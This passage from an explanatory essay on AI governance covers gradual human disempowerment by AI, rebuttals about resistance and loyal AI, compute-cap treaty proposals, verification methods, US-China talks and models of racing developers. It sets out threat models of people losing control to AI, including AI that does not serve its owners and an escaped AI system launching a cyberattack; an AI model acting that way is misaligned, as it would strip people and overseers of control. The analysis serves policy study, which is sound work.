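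The dilemma also depends on how much a state loses by keeping people in charge. If a state that delegated alone took only 2 points from the other, each government would do better to keep people in charge whatever its rival did. Large countries that can defend themselves might be in this position.

A small economic loss can still become serious if it recurs. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 5% a year because it keeps people in charge while the other grows by 8%. After 25 years the second is twice as large. If keeping people in charge instead reduced output once by 10% without slowing growth, the gap would stay at 10%. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is over which of these cases is closer to the truth, and nobody has good evidence yet.

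Competition among AI systems that need human help can give people bargaining power, but that power shrinks as AI improves. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AIs bidding for people's cooperation until the winner gains nothing over the losers. For example, if cooperation raises an AI's output from 80 to 100, people can demand up to 20. If AI improves until cooperation raises output only from 99 to 100, they can demand up to 1. Once AI no longer needs people, their cooperation is worth nothing, however many AIs compete.

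AIs that cared about people might still provide for them. But in the model, every AI that cares benefits when any of them helps people, so each would prefer that another provide the help. A divided world could contain many well-meaning AIs that together did too little.

### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such scenarios leave out most of what happens when a technology disrupts people's lives. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kulveit and his colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would slow it down, and that people in their account hardly organise, strike or rebel. He points to the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters whose union demanded rules on AI in 2023. Workers threatened by AI today are often highly skilled,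 so they may be better able to organise.

Jedlička expects AI to divide society. People whose jobs depend on it could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc, while people it excludes could form a resistance movement. Conflict between them might begin well before AI could run the economy, and could change which AI systems people build and where they allow their use. He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", because institutions differ so much. For example, the EU has strong traditions of workers' rights and social protection, while the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy.

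This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but resistance may not succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and his colleagues assume that a state with AI-enhanced security forces could contain a revolt. As with a coup, mass refusal is more likely to succeed early on, while companies and armies still depend on people.

Differences between countries do not solve the problem either. If Europe protected human decisions while the United States and China delegated them to AI, Europe would be like the state that earns 1 point in the example. It might accept the disadvantage, as it already does for other social protections, but this would be harder if its security were at stake.

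### Could loyal AI prevent it?

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that most versions of the danger depend on AI systems that do not serve their owners' interests. If AI systems do serve their owners, people could lose their jobs and still own the companies, data centres and land. Their AIs could invest for them, and governments could tax AI income and share it out. Davidson expects wealth and power to become very concentrated, but among people rather than AI systems.

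He finds it especially hard to see how national leaders and heads of AI companies would lose power. They could have truthful AI advisers to warn them. These leaders are also few and would face one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. The two-state example supports him on this. If each government answers a betrayal by delegating from then on, the betrayer gains 1 point in the first year and loses 3 in every later year, so even a rather impatient government should keep its word. However, the threat won't deter betrayal if one year's advantage is decisive or if the betrayal goes unnoticed.

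Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also argues that handing decisions to AI is not always a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a loyal AI could get them more of what they want. A patient who lets a better surgeon operate keeps control of her life as long as she can still choose another surgeon.

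Kulveit and his co-authors replied that ownership is less secure than it looks, because property and taxes depend on a state that enforces them. People without wages would therefore rely more on the state. A worker who loses her savings can still earn money, but someone who lives only on investments would have no income after losing them.

Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions that no person had really made. If it served the president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship. In his essay on shell games, he similarly argues that ordinary citizens can't count on having a superhuman adviser of their own, because companies and governments will build the most capable AIs and shape what they are loyal to. This doesn't answer Davidson's point about leaders, who could more easily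 have AI built to serve them.

Even leaders who see the danger might fail to agree. Another of the paper's authors notes that there is usually no obviously fair way to divide the gains from cooperation. Some leaders might accept a century of wealth in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. AI inspectors might help enforce a bargain, but rivals would fear that they were spies. Davidson himself points out that neither country would let the other's AI inspect its own until someone had checked the inspector.

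### Could people take their influence back?

Davidson also argues that people would have more time to respond to gradual disempowerment than to a coup, which might succeed before anyone could stop it. They could watch the problem develop, study it, and use AI to help correct it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a loss of influence is permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of restoring it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, as shareholders do when they appoint a chief executive.

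*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how that power could become useless. Governments that focus mainly on visible crises move experts from long-term planning to emergencies. As their own expertise declines, they rely more on AI, which further weakens their ability to challenge its advice. Eventually they would have to pay for years of training before officials could judge what had gone wrong, while AI could do the work immediately. The result could be *lock-in*, a situation so stable that later generations cannot change it, even though elections continue.

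Without remedies, human capacity in Sahoo's simulation falls past the point of recovery after 15 to 20 years. Procedures for challenging AI decisions, together with rules that reserve attention for high-impact problems, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. The dates depend on his assumptions about how quickly skills decay, so they are not a forecast. A real delay of ten years or more would be valuable, because people could use it to find better remedies.

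Kulveit cites the British monarchy as a precedent for formal authority without power. In the 13th century the king had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds. The tax authority still collects money in the monarch's name, but the monarch has little say in how the government uses it. One reader objected that this loss of power was not at all subtle. Charles I was beheaded after he defied Parliament, and opponents overthrew James II. The objection supports Jedlička's view that people fight to keep power. But the history gives less reassurance that lost power can be regained, because the monarchy was restored in 1660 and still lost most of its power in the end.

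### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and his colleagues propose measuring and strengthening human influence, limiting AI's influence, and studying how to keep whole societies aligned with human interests. Limits could include human approval for critical decisions, restrictions on AI ownership of property, and taxes on AI revenue. To strengthen human influence, governments could make democratic processes faster and more representative, and individuals could have AI delegates that argue for their interests.

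Good measurements would have to separate AI that helps people decide from AI that decides for them. Recording how often officials overrule the AI, and testing whether they could still do the work without it, might be more informative than counting how many officials use it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armies might not detect small losses of control until people had already given up their authority. It calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Researchers would need such a definition before they could say how close a country was to a dangerous threshold.

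Sahoo would deliberately accept some inefficiency. He would give long-term planning bodies budgets that politicians could not divert in a crisis. He would also require people to deliberate on some major decisions, even when AI could decide better, so that they keep the skill. In a divided world, rivals can avoid this waste by not adopting such rules, so a country is more likely to keep them if its competitors adopt them too.

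Kulveit and his colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They add that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. Without waiting for the others, any country could start recording which decisions people still make, since this would barely reduce its competitiveness. But a government that feared its rivals would probably want them to accept strict limits on delegating decisions to AI before it accepted the same limits itself.

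## The case for a binding agreement between rivals

If a government will accept limits only when its rivals do, it needs a promise from them and a way to check that they keep it. Supporters of a binding agreement argue that nothing weaker can work, because a country that holds back alone falls behind without making anyone much safer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but no other country did, another country's developers would probably catch up within a couple of years.

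Voluntary promises have a similar weakness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that even well-meaning companies have a competitive reason to neglect risks that fall mostly on others. It notes that some leading companies had already fallen short of their commitments to invest in safety. National laws have more force, but a developer can avoid them by moving abroad.

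How much a country should give up for an agreement depends on how dangerous AI is. Scher and his co-authors doubt that developers will learn to control superintelligence before they build it, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task. Anyone who thinks the risk is a tiny fraction of 10% will find a halt hard to justify, but might still accept milder limits to prevent wars or the spread of new weapons.

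### Aguirre's limits on computing power

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes such milder limits. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly intelligent, can do almost any task, and can act on their own. He wants companies to keep building systems that lack at least one of these properties, which he calls "Tool AI". A self-driving car, for example, acts on its own but does only one job.

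He would control the rest mainly through computing power, which is much easier to measure than intelligence. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. They would report the computing power behind any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and nobody could exceed 10²⁷, which was more than any developer had used when he wrote. He would also cap a system's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do. The speed limit matters because people would struggle to supervise a system that worked thousands of times faster than they could.

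Companies that built systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if nobody could show that they had been careless. In some cases their executives could face criminal charges. A company could avoid this stricter liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control. Governments would later add licences, with harder tests for more capable systems. Any country could change its liability law without waiting for a treaty, so the liability rules could come first.

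Much of the enforcement would rely on the AI chips themselves. Owners can already lock a stolen phone remotely, and manufacturers could build similar locks into AI chips to block connections with unapproved chips or disable them when a licence expires. Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal from a station. A signal travels at most 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km of the station.

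### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI, drawing on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked out such a halt in more detail, with much stricter limits than Aguirre's.

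| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Ban above 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval needed above 10²² |
| Further training of an old model | Counts towards the same cap | Ban above 10²³ FLOP |
| Speed of a running system | Cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second | No similar cap |
| Research | No general ban | Ban on work that advances towards superintelligence |
| Chips | Built-in locks and reporting | Register and monitoring of groups larger than 16 H100s |

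Members of the MIRI agreement would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move them to declared sites. They would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A developer training a medium-sized model would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only techniques on an approved list.

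The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. The ban would cover models less capable than today's best, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not make much better ones, possibly for decades.

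If a country broke the rules or refused to join, members would start with diplomacy, sanctions and a ban on chip exports. If those failed, they could disrupt its project by other means. The agreement would therefore still rest on something like the threat of sabotage that supporters of deterrence describe, but governments would have agreed beforehand on what was forbidden.

### A treaty without a world body

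Aguirre points out that states could enforce agreed rules themselves, as they do under many treaties. The MIRI draft adds a council whose first two members are the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto the decisions of a technical body that coordinates inspections. Each would also keep its own inspectors and spies, so neither would have to rely on international officials for information about the other.

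This might be more acceptable to Washington and Beijing than a world regulator. But the MIRI draft is meant to include nearly every country, and members would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out. If it succeeded, it would be a global institution run by two governments. A treaty binding only the two powers would avoid this but leave everyone else free to continue.

A promise is also worth little without a good chance of catching a state that breaks it. In the earlier example of two states that each gain by handing decisions to AI, a 3-point penalty deters cheating only if a cheat has more than a one-in-three chance of being caught. A heavier penalty would work with a lower chance of detection, but a nuclear power can resist heavy penalties.

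### SALT I and the INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union each checked whether the other kept its promises without relying on a global inspector. Under SALT I, signed in 1972, they froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Each used its own satellites to count the other's launchers, which worked because missile silos are large and hard to move. Both promised not to interfere with those satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them, and a joint commission discussed suspected violations.

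SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides fitted several warheads to the missiles they kept, so their arsenals grew more powerful during the freeze. A limit on computing power could fail in the same way if developers learn to do more with each chip.

The United States and the Soviet Union went further in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. They banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, and let each other's inspectors watch. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The United States later detected what it believed was a banned Russian missile and accused Russia of a violation, but could not make Russia correct it. The treaty collapsed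 when the United States withdrew in 2019.

These treaties show that bitter rivals can accept intrusive checks. AI chips are harder to inspect than missiles, however, because they have many more uses. Inspectors who find 10,000 chips also have to learn what the chips are computing, and the owner may have commercial and military secrets on them.

### How states could check an AI agreement

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four parts, which suit different methods. States need to confirm that developers trained and used their models as declared, that the models' test results are genuine, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has secret data centres.

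| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other national means | Large sites, their power supply and cooling | Small sites and the purpose of the work | In use |
| Chip registers | Chips that a factory made but no owner declared | Chips lost before the count and false records | Sales data exist, but no shared register |
| Inspections of data centres | Missing, extra or altered equipment | Undeclared sites and disguised computation | Long used in arms control, untried in an AI treaty |
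| Security features inside chips | The models, code and data a chip used | Work on insecure or secretly altered chips | Major problems unsolved |
| Network taps and power sensors | Work that does not match the declaration | Work designed to look like the declared work | Needs development and testing |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that a member of staff reveals | Projects whose staff are loyal or frightened | Could start soonest |

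A state can spot a rival's data centres by satellite without the rival's consent. Consent helps because each side can promise not to hide its sites and can explain what the other sees. Even so, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement to stronger methods.

Registers are easier to start with new chips because so few factories make them. Officials could compare each factory's output with what buyers declare. Older chips are harder to trace, but Scher and colleagues insist on finding them even if new chips soon outnumber them. A secret project needs a certain number of unmonitored chips, regardless of how many monitored ones exist elsewhere.

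Inspectors can match the serial numbers of chips at a site against the register, but they need technical proof of what the chips computed. For example, a developer could load the code and data it claims to have used onto a secure computer that both governments had examined. The computer would rerun randomly chosen training steps and compare the results with saved copies of the model. If the developer had falsified 5% of the steps, checking 60 would catch at least one false step about 95% of the time. Inspectors could also use power meters to check whether the declared work accounted for all the electricity the chips used.

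Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the equipment. China would have little reason to trust a record from an American chip, since the manufacturer might have built in a secret way to alter it. Separate devices that both sides inspect could help, and engineers could attach some of them to existing chips. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the chips' own records and the separate devices until researchers make substantial progress.

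Their methods are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The MIRI limits cover much smaller projects, since 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. Current verification research therefore supports a high cap like Aguirre's better than a low one. A model might still be dangerous even if perfect checks showed that its developer had kept within the cap.

### The US-China talks

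Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026. The second meeting, in Washington on 24 September, launched a formal dialogue on AI, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The May meeting may have helped prepare for the dialogue.

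The two governments worded the agreement differently. The White House wrote that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Chinese government's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". More seriously, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents either side would have to report. Neither president wanted a halt, and *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both had rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to slow development.

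Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Discussing these methods could help prepare for a treaty, because governments that test models differently will struggle to agree on whether one is dangerous. After the meeting, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

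That promise is broader than the one Xi made with President Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because an officer who spends two seconds on each target an AI system proposes and approves them all still counts as "involved". Neither government has explained how the other could check even that minimal involvement.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" but did not define superintelligence. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

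The new American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who saw the chip restrictions as a threat to the improvement in relations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also lists export controls among the unresolved disputes. Export controls matter for a treaty because China would presumably want access to chips in return for accepting limits on their use.

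The talks resemble the first stage that Scher and colleagues recommend, in which governments build confidence and share information before they accept limits. Trump and Xi have agreed to discuss risks and report accidents, but a treaty would require them to stop their own companies from building something valuable.

### Autonomous weapons

Negotiators talked for 13 years about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, before governments agreed in November 2026 to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to produce a text, The Science Diplomat (November 2026) reported.

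The talks grew out of a convention on conventional weapons, which governments used in 1995 to ban lasers designed to cause permanent blindness before armies had come to rely on them. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because armies already value them. The convention's members normally decide by consensus, so the United States or Russia could block a binding text. The Pentagon also wants its Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027, more than a year before the experts' deadline.

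Verification would also be difficult. A drone that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that does not, and its owner could change the software after an inspection. A useful agreement might therefore add to any limits on the machines rules on training, records of attacks and command responsibility, which investigators could examine later.

### Outside assessors in the laboratories

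Outsiders have recently gained more access to two American developers than any treaty gives them. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but cannot veto them.

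OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and can publish its findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These assessors could learn what an inspector needs to see, and how to report a problem without revealing trade secrets. Like the inspectors at Votkinsk, they can notice changes that a short visit would miss. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors, whereas the Soviet Union could not choose which Americans watched its factory. A Chinese official would have little reason to rely on them, and they have no equivalent role in Chinese laboratories. The two governments could start by exchanging a few inspectors at data centres that hold no secrets, to test the equipment and procedures before trusting them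 with anything important.

### Will it take a crisis?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. The paper finds little reason for the United States to accept an international limit on an industry it could regulate itself. It also argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its models' confidential weights and training processes. The MIRI draft would require this kind of access, since inspectors would examine all the code and data for a medium-sized training run.

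Chatham House sees obstacles beyond the rivalry. Regulators often have to rely on what companies tell them, because they lack the money and expertise to test models themselves. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion. Governments also disagree about basic facts, and they cannot enforce a rule if they cannot agree on whether someone has broken it.

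The crisis argument has some historical support. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in October 1962. By the following August they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Chatham House may be too pessimistic about modest steps, since Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel for AI incidents without a comparable scare, but the two governments have not agreed on anything like the test ban.

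Waiting for a crisis to prompt an agreement is also a poor plan. Everyone understood what the missiles in Cuba could do, but after a cyberattack by an escaped AI system, each government might blame the other. A crisis might also be too small to change minds, or so large that little is left to protect. It therefore makes sense to draft treaties and test verification equipment now, even for people who think no government will sign soon, because officials in a crisis tend to use the plans they already have.

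### Secret projects

A government might sign an agreement and then train a forbidden model in secret. In the study of data centres discussed earlier, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 H100s. At full speed, these chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours but would need more than three years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷. A low limit gives more protection if regulators misjudge which models are dangerous, but a cheating government can also break it much sooner.

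Scher and colleagues reply that a secret project also needs skilled people. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the forbidden research, few enough that governments could interview many of them and reward those who report violations. Several imperfect checks can also work well together if they are independent, like the separate teams of testers in the earlier example.

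These checks would not be fully independent, though. A government that could frighten its engineers into silence would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Fewer people may also know about a project as AI systems do more of the research.

A country could also break the agreement openly. The MIRI draft lets countries keep their chips, so one that left could start a large training run quickly. If everyone destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on members to act quickly against anyone who left.

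### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years. Developers could then train models as capable as the weakest ones the treaty originally banned, without telling anyone. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

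Aguirre accepts that limits on computing power will become harder to maintain, and that governments may have to lower them or replace them with rules based on risk. He regards the plan as a way to gain time. MIRI proposes restricting the research itself, which would slow the improvement in algorithms but is much harder to enforce, because a new algorithm may fit on a few pages and officials would have to distinguish forbidden work from similar research on medicine or self-driving cars. Without some restriction on research, though, a treaty lasting decades would eventually have to cover ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues themselves consider unacceptable.

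### Abuse of enforcement power

A government that can track chips, question researchers and stop training runs could use these powers against its critics or competitors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think the present course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and oversight by several countries. Baker and colleagues would leave small-scale computing alone and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips, so that no single government could switch off another's data centres.

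These safeguards would protect the two leading powers better than anyone else. The council in the MIRI draft must agree unanimously to approve a surprise inspection, which appears to let the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites. A smaller country outside the council would have no such veto. The draft also presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A laboratory that exceeded a limit by mistake might have to prove that it had no such aim while other countries considered sabotage.

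A treaty could reduce this danger by giving smaller countries seats on the council, allowing appeals and requiring evidence of intent before any use of force. Each change would slow the response to a real attempt at superintelligence. The tolerable delay depends partly on how carelessly developers would behave in a race.

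## Does competition make developers less careful?

Many arguments about an AI race assume that a developer with rivals takes more risks than one without. Mathematical models show how this could happen and what would make it worse, but they are less useful as evidence that it does happen, because most of them assume the effect. The conduct of AI companies in 2026 offers some direct evidence, but it is hard to interpret.

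### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that several later models extend. Teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.

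The winner's AI then either works or causes a disaster that hurts everyone equally. The chance that it works is the winner's safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

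Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s* and wins, the follower can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. To win instead, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also roughly what it can then expect to gain. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ / *e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

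*s* = min(1, Δ / *e*)

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. A lead of 0.3 raises the safety level to 0.6 and lowers the risk to 40%.

The follower's choices confirm the first result. When the leader's safety level is 0.2, the follower expects a payoff of 0.1 if it loses and slightly less than 0.1 if it overtakes, so it stays behind. If the leader raised its safety to 0.3, the follower would overtake, because it could expect nearly 0.2 by overtaking and only 0.15 by losing. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula for the leading team.

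In this model, a team with no rivals would choose total safety, because the only drawback of precautions is slower development, and speed matters only for beating rivals. The model therefore assumes that all the danger comes from competition. Real developers might hurry even without a rival, for example to earn money or to cure diseases sooner.

### More teams and more information

The table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2.

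| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all these cases, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. When capabilities range from 0 to 6, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners, the risk at an enmity of 0.5 is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

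More surprisingly, information about capabilities can make teams less careful. Teams without it cannot tell whether taking more risks with safety would help them, but a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take them. Taken literally, this is an argument against the openness that a treaty to end the race would need. But each team in the model chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do.

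### Luck and the danger of being slightly behind

In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. In this version, a race is "decisive" if a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Cutting corners improves that chance only slightly in an indecisive race, so states usually take fewer risks.

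Luck also changes how information affects safety. The race is safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are far apart in capability have little reason to compete hard. The danger arises when they learn they are close, because a small cut in safety could then win the race.

Emery-Xu et al. use the missile race of the 1950s as their historical example. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that false beliefs can speed up a race, but weaker evidence about whether the engineers were careless.

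Trager also worked with Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe on *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which states can wait until they understand a technology better. In the meantime, they can use a powerful version they understand poorly or a weaker one they understand well. Under these assumptions, safety research can increase the risk.

Suppose the powerful version of an AI system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster and the weaker version has a 5% chance. Both states fear the powerful version, so they use the weaker one. Researchers then reduce the powerful version's risk to 15%. If a state now decides that risk is worth taking and switches, the risk it creates rises from 5% to 15%. Everyone is safer than at the start only if researchers get the powerful version's risk below 5%.

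This happens only if states were avoiding the powerful version because it was dangerous. Bitter rivals may already be using it, in which case any improvement in its safety helps. The finding is therefore a reason to be wary of partial fixes when rivals are showing restraint, but a poor reason to stop safety research when the race is already reckless.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also disagree with the earlier two-team model, in which a larger lead always made the race safer. In their model, a state that is somewhat behind can be the most dangerous if it badly wants to win and its existing technology gives it a fair chance. It deploys early because it expects to lose otherwise. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely, and if it were hopelessly behind, it would not bother.

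The difference comes from the assumption that a state can win while it is still behind. If that is true of AI, export controls that keep China slightly behind could make its developers more reckless.

### When would rivals slow down?

Some company leaders have said that they would slow down if everyone did. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

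Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can watch each other and stop racing. If the risk is high enough compared with the profits, each wants to stop as long as the other does. Two firms that trust each other and see each other's decisions immediately will not race forever. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly, or each suspects that the other will never stop, both may continue until disaster. More information usually helps because firms can respond to it, but a firm that would quickly notice its rival stopping may wait for the rival to stop first.

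*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can pause while safety research catches up and then resume. Only racing is stable if the danger is low, and only restraint is stable if it is high. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. So even firms that care only about profit can remain cautious under competition. But the firms in this model know how great the danger is, whereas real developers disagree about it enormously.

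*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much competition matters in the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It estimates that three racing laboratories would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule designed to serve their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%. If only one laboratory adopted the slower pace, the others would slow down too, but not as much. Requiring all three to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety, without limiting their speed, would still leave a 54% chance of catastrophe.

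Gan presents these figures as illustrations. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition until the laboratories chose to go that fast. Impatience and each laboratory's disregard for the harm to others explained less than a tenth of the pressure for speed, so he attributed the rest to competition. The calculation shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but it doesn't measure how strong competition actually is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no amount of competition is consistent with the assumed speed.

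### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a simplified race, where each player chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

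In the tests that the researchers had planned in advance, participants were about as likely to choose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 participants. People were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one, and they also tended to do so more when they were behind.

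The second finding fits the idea that whoever is behind in a race becomes reckless, but the evidence for it is weak. It came from a search after the planned tests had failed, and it depended on what the players had just done. More importantly, the experiment can't show whether competition made people less careful, because nobody played without a rival. The risk also fell on the player who took it, as in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier race model, whereas the main worry about advanced AI is that a developer will endanger everyone else.

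### Pauses and resignations in 2026

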